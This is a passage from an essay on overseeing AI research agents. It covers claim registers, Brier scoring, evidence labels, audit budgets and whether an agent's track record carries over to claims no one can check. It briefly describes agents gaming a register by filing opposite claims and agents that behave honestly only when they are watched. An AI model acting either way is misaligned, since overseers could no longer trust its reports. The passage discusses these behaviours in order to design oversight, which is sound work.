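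The register has to score every entry, or an agent could file opposite claims and later point to the one that turned out to be true. One suitable measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Lower scores are better. Suppose an agent files two entries, one giving a 90% probability that a gene speeds up healing and the other giving a 90% probability that it does not. The true claim scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and the false one scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, for an average of 0.41. If the agent had expressed uncertainty by giving each claim 50%, it would have averaged 0.25.

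A register also preserves failures, which journals seldom publish. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model trained partly on failed attempts to make crystals chose better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did.

The case for registering AI claims rests mainly on indirect evidence from human research. Bao and colleagues found that the share of papers whose abstracts reported at least one absent effect had been rising before ChatGPT appeared. They think preregistration may be one reason, along with other reforms of the same period.

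Bisht and colleagues accept that it would be hard to get everyone to agree on and use a central register. Companies may not want to reveal their ideas, but they could publish a digital fingerprint of each entry and reveal the text later. Somebody would then have to make sure they also revealed the failures.

The longest delay is the wait for the instrument. Even once it is available, the instrument may test only a few of the claims. Euclid's first images, for example, covered ten of 1,346 new lens candidates. By the time the scores arrive, the developer may have replaced the agent several times. The scores will still show which claims were true, but they may be weak evidence of how far to trust the current version.

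### Acting on unconfirmed claims

People can't treat every unconfirmed claim as worthless, because they need such claims to decide what to test. They can label each one by the strongest test it has passed. Ding and colleagues rank tests on an eight-step scale, from formal proof down to a model's opinion of its own work, according to how hard it is to pass without being right. Physical measurements and simulators share a step, which is awkward for biology, where a simulation can be badly wrong about a cell. A laboratory might prefer a simpler scale:

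| Label | What people know | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | An agent made the claim, and perhaps an AI reviewer liked it | Choosing what to check |
| Traced | The claim matches the data, code and logs | Cheap further analysis |
| Proxy passed | A related quantity came out as predicted | Planning a direct test |
| Measured | The claim passed a direct test with a known rate of false passes | Building further work |
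| Measured twice | A method based on a different principle agreed | Decisions that are hard to reverse |

The label applies to the claim, not to the agent. Ding and colleagues give the example of an astronomy agent that decides where to point a telescope and then interprets the spectrum. The observation shows whether the agent pointed the telescope well, but it may not test the interpretation. Readers can easily trust the interpretation more because the pointing was good.

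Laboratories also need limits on building further work on unconfirmed claims, because each added claim makes it more likely that at least one is false. If a project depends on five independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or 33%. An agent that overconfidently gave each claim a 90% chance would calculate 59%. One possible rule would let an agent build on any number of unconfirmed claims in software, but allow no more than one in any project involving animals, patients or months of laboratory time. The records should link each claim to those it depends on, so that when one fails, people can find everything built on it.

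Scarce tests should go first to claims where the result could change a decision. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being true, and the next project costs $1 million and is wasted if the claim is false. A reliable $50,000 test would save an average of $200,000 by stopping the project in the 20% of cases where the claim is false. If the project costs only $100,000, the average saving is $20,000, which is less than the price of the test, so the laboratory would do better to skip it.

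Some scientists will object that this oversight slows useful research. Many discoveries began with somebody acting on a hunch, and a rule that delays false claims also delays true ones. Random audits also use up tests that could have found more binders. At the success rates in the binder campaign, a laboratory with 60 tests would expect about 29 binders from Claude's top-ranked designs and 16 from a random draw.

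The rules allow people to act on hunches. Peltz could still have tested Co-Scientist's drugs on liver cells straight away, because that experiment was itself the check. The limits apply when the next step is expensive or could hurt someone. In those cases, false claims also slow science by wasting money and time. A laboratory could use 45 of the 60 tests in each round on the best-ranked claims and 15 on claims drawn at random. After four rounds it would have results for 60 randomly drawn claims, but it could combine them only if the agent hadn't changed much.

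A fixed rule still has some drawbacks. A patient who has no other treatment may reasonably accept a drug on weaker evidence, and the rule would have to allow for that.

### Does a good record carry over?

Audits and blind tests cover claims that somebody can check. An agent that does well on those claims may do no better than guessing on the rest. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training agents on tasks that people can supervise and relying on the skill to generalise to tasks they can't, but nobody can directly measure whether the skill has generalised.

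A method's record seems more likely to carry over to new claims when they resemble the old ones, but people often can't tell in advance whether they do. AlphaFold's confident models of single proteins with no experimental structure agreed with chemical links measured in human cells about as well as experimental structures did. However, predictors that did well on proteins did poorly on RNA unless a related structure was already known. In the binder campaign, the designs for maltose-binding protein had high confidence scores, but none of them bound.

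An agent's record on checkable claims may not show how reliable it is on uncheckable ones, because the two kinds of claim tend to differ. For example, cryo-electron tomography works best on large, common complexes. An agent could have an excellent record on those and still be wrong about small proteins that bind only briefly, because predicting brief binding may be a different problem.

An agent's good habits may carry over to unchecked work better than its knowledge does. An agent that reports its failed runs and admits uncertainty when people are checking might do the same when they aren't. But if training rewarded those habits only where somebody could check, the agent may have learned to show them only there.

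Bowkis and colleagues point out that most sciences eventually correct such errors because later experiments expose them. They worry more about AI safety research, where the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. Discovering an error late is usually tolerable in a crystal laboratory but may not be in a hospital.

New instruments let people measure whether an agent's success rate on claims they can check carries over to claims they can't yet check. Ding and colleagues describe a method called sandwiching, in which people without expert knowledge supervise an AI system and experts who know the answers then score the result. An old instrument can stand in for the non-experts' limited knowledge, and a new one for the experts' answers. With a register of claims, people could compare an agent's success rate on claims that were checkable when it filed them with its rate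 on claims that only a later instrument could check. If the rates were 80% and 78%, they would have some reason to extend their trust to claims that still can't be checked. If the second rate were 50%, they should discount those claims. In either case, the first claims a new instrument can check are probably the easiest of those that were out of reach, so the success rate for the rest could be lower still.
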